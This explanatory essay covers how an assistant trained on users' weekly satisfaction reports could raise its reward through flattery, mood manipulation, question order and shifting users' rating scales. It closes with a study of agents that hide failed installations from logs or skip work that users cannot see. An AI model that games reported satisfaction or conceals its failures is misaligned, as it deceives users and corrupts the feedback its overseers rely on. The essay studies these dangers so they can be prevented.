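The developer also has to estimate the weight of mood in the report, whose true value is 0.4. The obvious way is to flatter a random selection of users, record everyone's mood and report, and run a regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant. The estimated weight can be wrong even if mood is measured perfectly.

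Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, illustrates the problem using a hallway light that has a switch at each end. Alice sees the light come on, knows that she didn't touch her switch, and concludes that Uma flipped the other one. The switches are flipped independently, but once Alice knows that the light is on, she can use what she knows about one switch to infer something about the other.

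In the Sunday example, the light is the user's mood, one switch is flattery, and the other could be a good night's sleep. Among users in an equally good mood, those who got no flattery probably slept well. A comparison of users in the same mood is therefore between flattered, tired people and unflattered, rested ones.

Suppose sleep, U, adds directly to mood, so M = 2f + U, and also adds 0.2U to the report. If sleep isn't recorded, the regression gives R = 0.6h + 0.5f + 0.6M, whereas the true weights are 0.9 for flattery's effect through beliefs and 0.4 for mood. The estimated total effect of flattery is still correct, at 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.7, so a check against the randomised trial would not reveal the error.

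If the developer subtracts both estimated effects, the two errors cancel only for the kind of flattery in the trial. Persuasion that doesn't change mood adds 0.9 to the report, but the developer subtracts 0.5, so 0.4 leaks into the reward. A joke that raises mood by one point adds 0.4 to the report, but the developer subtracts 0.6, so the assistant loses 0.2 by telling it. The assistant would gain 0.2 for each point it lowered the user's mood.

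### When experience feeds both kinds of path

The developer could have avoided every leak so far with the right equations. Once the afterglow is back in the graph, however, two user models fit every experiment equally well but give different rewards.

If the developer approves the help path and blocks the afterglow, the user's experience earns credit for its effect on the report through beliefs but not through mood. To calculate the reward, the developer needs the beliefs the user would have after the assistant's action and the mood the same user would have had after the baseline.

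For example, an assistant can either leave a user's Thursday evening free, which is the baseline, or send the user to a choir. The report is 1 if the user gives a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The user gives a thumbs-up only if they believe the evening went well and are in a good mood. A good evening produces both, and a bad evening produces neither. Half of the users have a good evening under either plan.

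That description fits two very different towns. In Easytown, half of the people enjoy any evening and the other half enjoy none. In Mixedtown, half of the people love company and hate being alone, and the other half are the opposite. To score the choir, the developer combines each user's beliefs after the choir with their mood after a free evening:

- In Easytown, the half who enjoy everything would give a thumbs-up, so the average is 0.5.
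- In Mixedtown, nobody enjoys both evenings, so the average is 0.

Towns with a mixture of these people can give any value in between. The baseline average is 0.5, so the credit for the choir can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.

No ordinary experiment can tell the towns apart. If the developer assigns evenings at random, half of each group gives a thumbs-up in both towns. The results are also identical if the developer makes sure everyone has a good evening, or sets people's moods or beliefs directly. The average depends on how many people would enjoy both evenings, which can't be observed because each person has only one Thursday evening that week. Shpitser describes the general result that, when this problem occurs, two causal models with the same diagram can agree on every observation and intervention but disagree about the path-specific effect.

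The variable that causes the trouble, here the user's experience, is a *recanting witness*, as Tuesday's beliefs were when the assistant passed on the news about the local choir. The name refers to a witness who changes their testimony, because the calculation needs one value of the user's experience for the approved path and a different value for the blocked one. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, a variable is a recanting witness if the action has an arrow into it and both an approved path and a blocked path run through that arrow. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that in a graph without hidden variables, researchers can recover the effect along the approved paths from data if and only if there is no such variable. (In the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, the sentence that gives this criterion contains an extra "not", which reverses it.)

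There are several ways around the problem, and each has a price.

One option is to treat the afterglow as an approved path. Every path through the user's experience then earns credit, so experience is no longer a recanting witness (a variable that lies on both approved and unapproved paths). This is an ethical choice, but it also makes the reward much easier to estimate.

Another option is to use a report in which the effects of beliefs and mood add together. In the example with help and flattery, the developer needs only the average belief under the action and the average mood under the baseline, and doesn't need to know which beliefs go with which moods. In the choir example, a thumbs-up requires both a good opinion and a good mood, and the developer can't calculate how often users have both from two separate averages. A thumbs-up is therefore probably a worse reward for this purpose than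 a number from 0 to 10, though the effects may not add together in the number either.

The developer could also observe the same person under both plans. Shpitser notes that an experiment can do this if it can return the person to their earlier state, for example by waiting for the effects to wear off. A user who answers a question every Sunday could have a choir evening one week and a free evening the next, which would quickly distinguish Mixedtown from Easytown. This wouldn't work if the user made friends at the choir, because that effect would carry over into the free week.

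Finally, the developer could put an answer into the simulator, but would then have to decide how many simulated users enjoy both evenings, and any choice fits the data.

### Hidden causes and an assumption nobody can test

Unmeasured variables can cause the same problem even when no single variable lies on both an approved path and a blocked one. Shpitser calls a group of variables linked by hidden common causes a *district*. The effect is unrecoverable if an approved path enters a district from the action at one variable, a blocked path enters it from the action at another, and both paths continue to the outcome.

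This matters to a developer who has approved the afterglow. Poor health can spoil a user's week and also lower their mood on Sunday. If nobody records the user's health, experience and mood belong to the same district. The assistant's approved influence enters the district at experience and its blocked influence, the jokes, enters at mood, so the developer again cannot separate the two effects.

Hidden causes don't always prevent an effect from being recovered. In Shpitser's example, HIV patients take a drug for two months, and researchers want to know how much of its effect on survival comes from patients failing to take it regularly. The patients' general health is unmeasured and affects both side effects and survival. The effect can still be recovered because it excludes all of the drug's influence on side effects and survival that bypasses pill-taking. If pill-taking in the first month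 also changed side effects in the second, and the researchers wanted to exclude that route, pill-taking would become a recanting witness.

Even when there is no recanting witness and no troublesome district, the developer needs one more assumption. In the simplest case, it is that the mood a user would have been in without the jokes is independent of how that user would have answered with the jokes, at any given mood. Shpitser calls this untestable because it concerns the same user both with and without the jokes. A developer can easily make this assumption without noticing. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains that a common reading of a causal graph, as a set of equations with independent error terms, already includes it. Some statisticians prefer a weaker reading that includes only assumptions an experiment could check in principle, but under that reading these effects generally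 can't be recovered.

### Replacing the witness with a random twin

In 2023, Iván Díaz proposed a way around the recanting witness. The researcher replaces one of the two conflicting values with a random draw from the values found among similar people, called the *recanting twin*. In the choir example, the developer would combine a user's beliefs after the choir with the mood of a randomly chosen similar user after a free evening. The developer can calculate the result from ordinary experiments, because it no longer requires anyone to have had both evenings.

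In both towns, the twin calculation gives an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the choir and for the baseline, so the choir gets a credit of 0. That credit is correct in Easytown, but in Mixedtown the true value is −0.5.

In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how often the two calculations disagree. They proved that the results are identical when the outcome is linear in the witness and the later mediator, with no interaction between them. The twin effect is also zero whenever a path has no effect on anybody, so an assistant wouldn't get credit for a path that doesn't exist. If a path pushes everyone's outcome in the same direction, the twin effect has the right sign.

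None of this is guaranteed when a path raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others. Le and colleagues simulated 320 parameter combinations in each of several scenarios, with ten million simulated people per combination so that chance had almost no effect on the results. When the later mediator was continuous, the two calculations ranked the graph's four paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of combinations, depending on the scenario. (The abstract gives the highest figure as 56%.) They differed on whether the effect was positive or negative in 8.1% to 27.5% of combinations for the path through the witness alone, and in 18.4% to 36.7% for the path through both the witness and the later mediator.

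The researchers didn't choose the parameters to match any real setting, so these percentages don't estimate how often a real developer would go wrong. Some of the disagreements about sign were also tiny. The more worrying result is that disagreements became more common as the correlation between a person's two possible values of the witness became more negative, meaning that, as in Mixedtown, people who would do well under one treatment would do badly under the other. Nobody can measure that correlation directly.

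For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, such as a thumbs-up, Le and colleagues also derived limits, computable from data, on the difference between the two calculations. When the limit is small, the twin is a safe substitute. In the choir example the limit is 0.5, as large as the error in Mixedtown, so the developer would at least know not to rely on the twin.

### Using proxies for what nobody recorded

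The calculations above assume that the developer has recorded the user's experience. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) deals with an unrecorded witness by using two *proxies*, which are recorded variables that reflect it imperfectly.

For the Sunday question, suppose the hidden witness is the user's experience and the later mediator is mood. The proxies might be the user's bank and calendar records, Z, and a sister's account of the week, W. The method has three steps:

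1. Among users who got the baseline, find a function of W and mood that matches the average report for every combination of Z and mood.
2. Among users who got the assistant's action, find a function of W alone that matches the average of the first function for every value of Z.
3. Average the second function over the baseline users.

The result is the report users would give on average if their mood responded directly to the assistant's action and everything else stayed at the baseline. Subtracting the baseline report gives the effect of the cheering path.

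The proxies must meet strict conditions. Among users with the same experience, the sister's account must be unrelated to the assistant's action, to the bank and calendar records, and to the user's mood. This fails if the assistant can message the sister. The records may respond to the assistant's action, but among users with the same experience and the same assistant action, they must be unrelated to mood and to the report. This fails if a user looks at their bank balance just before answering. Both proxies must also be detailed enough to distinguish the kinds of week a user might have had. If there are five kinds, a yes-or-no record can't do this. The method also needs an untestable assumption of the kind described above.

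The method works well when its conditions hold. Wu and colleagues tested it on simulated data that met the conditions, with 1,000 people and 300 repetitions. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time in one set-up and 91.7% in another. Treating the proxies as the witness itself gave intervals that contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time. The test doesn't show how the method performs when the conditions fail.

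Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, handle the reverse case, in which researchers have recorded the witness but not a common cause of the treatment, witness, mediator and outcome. Here the proxies stand in for the hidden cause. One proxy must be unrelated to the treatment, witness and mediator among people with the same value of the hidden cause. The other must be unrelated to the witness, mediator and outcome among people with the same hidden cause and the same treatment. Both must be detailed enough to reflect all the variation in the hidden cause. Researchers must also assume the same kind of independence between a person's possible outcomes as before, but now among people with the same hidden cause.

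In their example, earlier studies had found that good prenatal care seemed to raise the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. One explanation is that good care persuades some women to stop smoking, and withdrawal may make pre-eclampsia worse. Bai and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of care through pre-eclampsia while excluding the path through smoking.

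Both methods estimate only the path that runs from the action through the later mediator to the outcome and bypasses the witness. In the Sunday case, this is the cheering path, which the developer wants to exclude. The help path runs through the witness, so neither method estimates it. The developer could still subtract the cheering path from the total. In the example with help and flattery, that would remove 0.8f and leave 0.6h + 0.9f, the same reward as with the missing arrow. Flattery would still earn more than help. To remove the persuasion path as well, the developer would have to repeat the procedure with beliefs in place of mood.

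Subtracting paths one by one gives a clear answer only if their effects add up. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample from American survey data on how a college-preparatory track in high school affects later wages by raising test scores. The hidden witness was a set of traits such as self-discipline. With everything else as it would be on the college track, the path through test scores raised wages by $3.18 an hour. With everything else as it would be on the general track, it lowered them by $3.47. The researchers suggest that higher test scores may not raise wages without the other traits. They also assume that the choice of track doesn't directly affect suspensions, fights or arrests, which they use as a proxy for those traits, and this assumption is open to dispute. If the estimates are right, a path like this would earn an assistant a reward or a penalty depending on what the developer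 holds fixed.

Both methods also require a record of the later mediator. Wu and colleagues leave the case where it is hidden to future work. That case includes the Sunday example, where the later mediator is the user's mood or beliefs. A questionnaire would again capture only an unknown share of the mood. The estimates also describe the assistant as it behaved when the data was collected, and training may since have led it to start writing to the sister.

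## What experiments on surveys and mood show about how people form a report

The flattery example used made-up weights. Psychologists and economists have measured some of the real ones, mostly for questions about life as a whole. The Sunday question covers only a week, so their figures apply roughly at best, but a developer can use them to get some idea of which arrows matter.

Whether mood distorts an answer also depends on the kind of question. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, distinguish evaluative questions about satisfaction with life, hedonic questions about feelings, and questions about meaning and purpose. If the developer asked how the user feels, the user's mood would be the right answer. But the Sunday question is evaluative, so a passing mood can distort the answer.

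### Working out an answer or remembering one

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four stages, following Roger Tourangeau and colleagues. The respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement, and picks a response. In the five-variable graph, the beliefs variable roughly covers recall and judgement. The graph has no variable for how the user interprets the question or turns a judgement into a number.

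The wording of a question can affect the first stage a good deal. On the Cantril Ladder, which Gallup uses in more than 140 countries, people place their lives on a ladder from worst to best. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) reached that conclusion by analysing the words that 1,581 British adults used in response to the question. An assistant trained on ladder answers would probably get more reward for helping with a pay rise than for helping with a choir, because of the question the developer chose.

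Schwarz and Strack's *Reports of subjective well-being* concentrates on the judgement stage. In their account, people construct an answer when asked, using whatever comes to mind, and a passing mood can override other information about their lives. The same event can raise or lower the answer, depending on how the person uses it. Thinking of last month's holiday will make a user feel better off if they count it as part of their life, but worse off if they compare an ordinary week with it. An assistant that brings up the holiday could therefore raise or lower the user's report, and the graph doesn't show which.

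People may also already know roughly how happy they are and retrieve that answer. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, a handbook chapter, also considers whether people add up how the parts of their lives are going or use whatever information comes to mind easily. It concludes that people have fairly stable ideas of how happy they are, and that their answers seem somewhat resistant to priming.

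Retrieving a stored answer would protect the reward against jokes, but it would also make the reward less useful, because a user who thinks of themselves as "a 7" would say 7 whether or not the plumber came that week. People seem to partly retrieve their answer and partly form it on the spot. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't* cites work by Krueger and Schkade in which people's answers to the same wellbeing question on two occasions correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. On the usual reading, 30% to 40% of the variation in a single answer did not persist to the second occasion.

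### Mood and the report

The best-known evidence that mood affects reports of satisfaction is Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one experiment, 61 undergraduates wrote vivid descriptions of a recent happy or sad event. In the other, 84 people were interviewed on sunny or rainy days. Those interviewed on sunny days reported more happiness and satisfaction with life, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore took this to mean that people treat their mood as information about their lives until they notice another explanation for it.

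These experiments were small. Dividing 84 people by weather, and again by whether the interviewer mentioned it, leaves at most about 21 in each group. With groups that size, a study reliably detects only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) or more. Smaller effects usually reach statistical significance only when chance makes them look larger than they are.

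A later team ran nine replications of these and similar experiments, with 118 to 401 participants each and 2,046 in all. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction or happiness, and the effects they did find were much smaller than the earlier ones. If each experiment compared two equal groups, the smallest experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, and the largest about 0.3 or more.

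Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, ran a larger test of weather, comparing daily conditions with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans, from all 50 states, over five years. Most weather conditions had no relation to life satisfaction. A sample of that size can reveal differences of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, so even the significant results may reflect very small differences. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that Lucas and Lawless also tested unseasonable days, and that the 1983 effect came from rainy days several days into a rainy spell. Both points count against a possible defence of the 1983 study, that only unusual days, like the first sunny day of spring, should matter.

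Weather is still an indirect test, because it works only if it changes people's moods. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports a more direct one, in which researchers induced good and bad moods and checked that most participants' moods had changed. Answers about work, health and personality changed little or not at all. Answers to a few questions, including one on job satisfaction, did seem to change, but the researchers ran so many tests that some such results would be likely by chance. The job satisfaction question would be worth testing again, because it is the closest of these to the Sunday question.

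An arrow from mood to report probably exists, but its weight should be much smaller than in the earlier examples, where jokes raised the answer from 5 to 7. If users' answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, that increase is a full standard deviation, and the nine experiments would easily have detected an effect half that size. An effect of a few tenths of a point is easier to defend. Even an effect that small could lead an assistant to tell jokes to raise its reward, since jokes take little effort.

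Replication Index, a blog that criticises weak findings in psychology, argues that laboratory mood experiments only show what can happen, because the experimenter sets up a situation in which mood matters and respondents in an ordinary survey aren't in that situation. This is a good reason to trust ordinary life-satisfaction surveys. But an assistant trained on users' satisfaction reports could learn to set up the same situation, so its developer needs to know how mood can affect those reports.

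Something that improves a person's mood can also lower their report. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review, describes an experiment that put participants in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their overall wellbeing higher but their own housing lower, presumably because their housing looked worse by comparison. In another experiment, people rated funny film clips more highly after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. So the old holiday photo might raise an answer about life and lower an answer about the week. A developer who subtracts a fixed amount for every rise in mood would then correct the answer about the week in the wrong direction. Similarly, an assistant rated on how cheering its jokes are might score higher if it mentioned bad news first.

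### What the user was asked just before

In 1988 Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The two answers were nearly unrelated when the happiness question came first, but correlated at about 0.66 when the dating question came first. This suggests that students who had just thought about dating used it to judge their happiness.

Question order still affects answers in newer data on health. *Question order sensitivity of subjective well being measures* reports a correlation between self-rated health and life satisfaction of 0.313 when the satisfaction question came first, 0.508 when the two questions were separated, and 0.643 when the health question came first. The share of variation the two answers have in common, which is the square of the correlation, rises from about 10% to about 41%. The differences were larger among people with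 chronic conditions.

Question order can change the correlation between two answers without changing the average answer. If half the users have had a good week at work and half a bad one, asking about work first might raise the first group's satisfaction answers by half a point and lower the second group's by half a point. A randomised trial would find an average effect of zero, so a developer who relied on it would subtract nothing from the reward. But an assistant that has read everyone's calendar can ask each user about whatever went well, and raise every answer by half a point.

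Gallup randomly assigned some of the Americans it surveyed to hear a series of political questions first. Deaton and Stone found that these people then rated their lives lower than the others did. A question about the direction of the country lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction. Deaton (2011) found that the effect on average ratings was much larger than that of even the worst of the financial crisis, and that it persisted deep into the interview, where it also affected answers about feelings and standard of living.

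None of the variables in the five-variable graph fits this effect well. Someone who has just answered a question about Congress is thinking about something different, though they may have had the same week, hold the same beliefs about it, and be in no noticeably worse mood. The graph needs a sixth variable for what is on the user's mind, with an arrow from the action and another to the report. Any system that chooses when to ask, or what to talk about first, can use this *asking path* to change the report.

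Survey designers can partly remedy this with a transition question. According to the World Happiness Report (2013), Gallup added one in 2009 to turn people's attention to their personal lives, and it removed over 80% of the effect of the preceding political question. The report warns that a transition question can have its own context effects, such as making people think of their family when they judge their lives overall. A developer could also have a separate program ask the satisfaction question at a time the assistant can't predict. This would stop the assistant from choosing the last remark before the question, but it would do less about the influence of a whole week of conversation, and Deaton's result suggests that a gap of a few minutes isn't enough.

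### One person's 70 is another's 80

Two users with equally good weeks may give different numbers because they use the scale differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these differences with calibration questions, whose true answer should be the same for everybody. They analysed responses from 3,358 American workers on Mechanical Turk who passed their quality checks. The workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the darkness of a circle, the curviness of some lines and the size of a region on an imaginary continent. They also rated short descriptions of situations, such as how good their memory would be if certain things were true of them.

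The researchers found that one person's ratings are roughly a straight-line function of another's. Two numbers therefore describe how a person uses the scale. The *shifter* is how far their answers sit above or below the average person's, and the *stretcher* is how much of the scale they use:

report = shifter + stretcher × wellbeing on a common scale

People who gave high ratings to circles and lines also tended to report higher wellbeing, though the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for the described situations, but some of that probably comes from people filling in missing details from their own lives. To check the method, the researchers asked people to rate their height on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. The adjustment raised the standardised link between the two from 0.49 to 0.85.

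A constant shifter cancels out of a reward that counts the gain over a baseline, but the stretcher does not. With made-up numbers, help worth one point on the common scale adds 1.5 points to the reward if the user's stretcher is 1.5, and 0.75 if it is 0.75. An assistant that divides its time between two such users would favour the first only because that user reports the same gain with a bigger number.

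Calibration can correct some of this. About three fifths of the differences in scale use were general, appearing across all kinds of question, and calibration questions about circles and lines can correct only that part. The correction barely changed the link between life satisfaction and facts such as income or marriage, but it changed several of the links for anxiety, because people's use of the scale differs more around 55, the average for anxiety, than around 70, the average for life satisfaction. The method works best for groups. Benjamin and colleagues found that, with few calibration questions, an estimate for one person is biased and noisy, and a reward needs an estimate for one person. A developer could ask the same user calibration questions for years, which would help.

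Differences in how people use the answer scale explain less of the spread in wellbeing answers than response errors do. Adjusting for both cut the variance of the answers by more than half. Roughly four fifths of that cut came from response errors and one fifth from scale use, so scale use accounts for a little over a tenth of the raw variance. Noise from response errors slows training, but it doesn't favour flattery over help. The Unjournal, which publishes outside evaluations, covered the work in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). Both reviewers praised it highly, though the researchers say the current version is interim and will be revised.

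Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that many respondents choose from a few focal points on the scale, and that less educated people are more likely to do so. If a user only ever answers 0, 5 or 10, most improvements in their week leave the answer unchanged and earn the assistant nothing, and then one small improvement raises the answer by five points. The assistant therefore has reason to concentrate on users who are close to giving a higher answer.

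The distances between points on the scale may also be uneven. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested how much this matters by replicating more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on wellbeing. Experiments had shown that people depart only mildly from even spacing. With departures of that size, the direction of an effect almost always held, but the relative size of two effects was unreliable. This is a problem for a path-based reward, because the relative size of the effects of help and flattery determines which one the assistant prefers.

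### When the scale changes

A user's reporting habits give the assistant another path to influence the report only if it can change those habits. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical person who rates their life 8 out of 10 and then has an experience that shows them how much better life can be. They now see their life as 8 out of 50, so an honest answer on the old 10-point form would be 1.6, although nothing in their life has got worse.

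An assistant rewarded for the report would lose more than six points by introducing this user to the experience. It would gain by keeping the user's idea of a good week modest, perhaps by saying that hardly anyone gets a ten. Neither action changes what happened during the week or, in the ordinary sense, what the user believes about it.

How often this happens is unclear. Benjamin and colleagues retested people after a median of seven weeks and estimated that nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher was persistent, but only about half of the variation in the shifter, a person's general tendency toward high or low numbers. That tendency therefore does change over time, for reasons nobody in the study traced. They also point out that a change in scale use could be mistaken for adaptation, the tendency of people's satisfaction to drift back after good or bad events. If a user's reports fall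 back to 6 a few months after the assistant finds them a better flat, the user may have stopped enjoying the flat, or may enjoy it as much as ever but have a higher standard for giving a 7.

Calibration questions would catch some of these changes. If talk about numbers makes a user rate everything higher, the ratings of the circle also go up, and the developer can subtract the increase. Benjamin and colleagues note that their method still detects a real gain in wellbeing when a good mood also inflates every answer. But calibration questions would miss the effect of a remark like "tens are for weeks like this one", which would raise the Sunday answer but not the rating of the circle.

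### Satisfaction changes what people remember

The help path depends on users knowing what happened to them. Wages are a good test of this because someone else also records them. Caliendo, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages*, linked a long-running German survey to social security records, which gave 59,118 pairs of reported and recorded wages. People under-reported their wages by 7.3% on average. Those with low pay tended to overstate it, while the best-paid twentieth understated theirs by 13.5%. The arrow from experience to beliefs is strong here, but respondents could check their payslips.

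The errors people make in reporting their pay are related to their satisfaction. When Caliendo and colleagues used people's own figures, an extra €1,000 a month went with a rise of 25.4% of a standard deviation in satisfaction with income. When they used official records, the rise was 20.2%, about a fifth smaller. A developer who learns about a user's week by asking the user should expect a similar problem, and would overestimate how much the user's experience affects the satisfaction report.

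One explanation is that satisfaction affects memory. Prati (2017), in *Hedonic recall bias*, found that people who are satisfied with their wage tend to over-report it and dissatisfied people tend to under-report it. But some people may instead give high numbers to every question, as Benjamin and colleagues' shifter would suggest, or report the wage they aspire to, a possibility Caliendo and colleagues mention. The gap between the two data sources also narrowed in comparisons of changes within the same person, which fits a stable personal habit better than a memory that changes with satisfaction from year to year.

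Prati (2018) gives more direct evidence, from people's memories of when their wages were cut. Satisfied people remembered the cut as longer ago than it was, and satisfaction was partly the cause. To separate the effect of satisfaction on memory from the reverse, Prati used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts satisfaction and should affect the remembered date only through satisfaction. The causal conclusion depends on that assumption, which data can't fully confirm.

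The same pattern appears in how people remember their own happiness. Prati and Senik (2022) found that happy people remember their lives improving more than they did, and unhappy people exaggerate the decline. Mood on a single day may have a similar effect. *The temperature effect on perceived income* examines how the weather on the interview day affects the income people report in a Chinese health survey. It proposes that heat worsens mood and that a bad mood brings back unpleasant memories, but describes its evidence for this mechanism as suggestive.

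So the graph probably needs the missing arrow from mood to beliefs, and it may also need one from satisfaction back to beliefs. The second arrow would create a loop, because beliefs affect satisfaction, and satisfaction affects what the user remembers, which is part of what they believe. The path-specific calculation assumes a graph without loops, because it computes each variable from its causes, which must be computed first.

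A developer can remove the loop by giving each week its own copy of every variable, so that this week's satisfaction affects next week's memories. But then last week's flattery also affects this week's report. Suppose a fifth of any rise in the answer carries over to the following week. A compliment that raises one week's answer by one point then adds 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 points in total. If half carried over, it would add 2. So blocking the compliment's effect only in the week it was given isn't enough. Nobody has measured the real fraction for a weekly question.

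Records kept by somebody else avoid much of this, which is another reason to use the plumber's invoice. When there is no record, the developer should measure improvement by subtracting last month's answer from this month's. The developer should not ask the user whether things have got better, because Prati and Senik's result means that a cheerful user will say yes.

### Pushing on an arrow for months

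In all of these experiments, the influence on respondents stayed the same whether or not it changed their reports. Each experiment studied one film, question order or spell of weather and compared average responses. None tested a system that tries many approaches on the same person for months and keeps whichever raises the reported score.

Such a system could raise reports substantially even if the average effect is near zero. Suppose there are a hundred ways to cheer a user up, and their effects on the report follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 standard deviations and a standard deviation of 0.2. A study that tested one picked at random would usually find no effect. An assistant that could identify the best of the hundred would raise the report by about 0.55 standard deviations, or roughly a point on the Sunday scale. Single answers are too noisy for it to find the best one quickly,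 but an assistant with a million users can pool what it learns. The effect may weaken if a user gets tired of the same trick or begins to notice it, much as people in the 1983 study discounted their mood once someone mentioned the rain.

Survey respondents also differ from an assistant's users because they agreed to an interview, whereas app users can ignore a satisfaction question. The effect sizes below therefore measure how much single, untargeted influences changed survey respondents' answers.

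| Arrow | Best evidence | Approximate size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience → beliefs | Caliendo and colleagues, for wages | Reported wages 7.3% too low on average | High for pay, low for anything without a record |
| Mood → report | Nine experiments with 2,046 people; Lucas and Lawless | Probably under 0.3 standard deviations for life satisfaction | Fairly high for ordinary moods, low for deliberate cheering |
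| Mood → beliefs | *The temperature effect on perceived income* | Unknown | Low |
| What is on the user's mind → report | Deaton and Stone; Deaton | Larger than the effect of the financial crisis; a transition question removed over 80% | High that it exists, moderate on size |
| Scale habits → report | Benjamin and colleagues | A little over a tenth of the variance in answers | High that it exists, moderate on size |
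| Change in scale use → report | An imagined case and indirect signs from retests | Unknown | Low |
| Satisfaction → recalled facts | Prati; Caliendo and colleagues | Up to a fifth of the apparent link between pay and satisfaction with it | Moderate that it exists, low on size |

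## What human feedback reveals when the user's beliefs must be modelled

A user whose assistant spent the week arguing with an insurer may have only a summary the assistant wrote to go on. The user rates what they think the assistant did, which may not be what it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of feedback from people in this position. In the five-variable graph, the theory mostly concerns the arrows into beliefs.

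### Rating what seems to have happened

The theory starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots on people's judgements. A person compares two runs of the system, s and s′, and picks the better one. If G(s) is the true value of a run to that person, the standard model assumes

chance of picking s = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better run. With enough comparisons, a developer can work backwards from these chances to G, up to a constant added to every run. The constant doesn't matter, because it never changes which run is best.

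This assumes that the person sees the whole run. Lang and colleagues instead show the person an observation o, such as a log file, and add a *belief function* B(s | o), the probability that the person assigns to each possible run after seeing o. The person then values the observation at the average value of the runs that might lie behind it:

apparent value of o = sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G(s)

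The only condition on B is that the probabilities add up to 1, so it can describe a gullible user or a paranoid one. If the developer trains the system in the standard way and a given run always produces the same observation, the policy that scores best in training is the one with the highest average apparent value. A perfect reasoner who knew the system's policy exactly would not be misled on average, but hardly any user knows that much about their assistant.

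Apparent value can be too high or too low. Averaged over a policy's runs,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate and apparent value are both higher, and *overjustification* if its average underestimate and true value are both lower. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan the next step.

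Suppose training settles on a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. By the equation above, its average overestimate must be higher than the best policy's, or its average underestimate must be lower. It must therefore show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

### How suspicious a user has to be

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The user sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the user, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

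When the log mentions only the drivers, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Call the probability they assign to a hidden failure their suspicion. Hiding and logging lead to different logs only if the installation fails. A logged failure lowers the apparent value by 5, and a hidden one lowers it by suspicion × (5 + r). Hiding therefore beats logging in training whenever

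suspicion < 5 / (5 + r)

The table applies the formulas from Lang and colleagues with r = 1. At that value the threshold is 83%, so a user who thinks a silent log is as likely as not to conceal a failure still trains the agent to conceal failures.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
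| 50% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries, with errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries, with errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing successfully, the more suspicious user trains the agent to behave correctly. When the chance is 10%, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but neither user trains it to do so. The trusting user trains it to hide failures, while the suspicious user trains it to attempt an installation it expects to fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up.

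In a second example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. If the user takes silence as a sign of success, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Otherwise, it prints a long log that the user would rather not read. Standard training never produces the quiet installation the user wants, however much the user trusts silence.

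An assistant that reports on its week's work on Sunday could go wrong in the same two ways. It might leave out a phone call that went badly, or it might spend Thursday photographing the new tap as evidence of its work.

### What a developer can recover

In these examples the developer ignores the fact that the user sees only part of the run. Lang and colleagues then ask what the developer could learn by taking it into account, supposing that they know B exactly. The comparisons now determine G up to an added constant and up to what the researchers call the *ambiguity*. This is the set of changes to G that meet two conditions:

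- The change must come from altering the rewards for individual states, which add up to the value of a run.
- For every observation, the change must average to zero over the runs, weighted by the user's beliefs.

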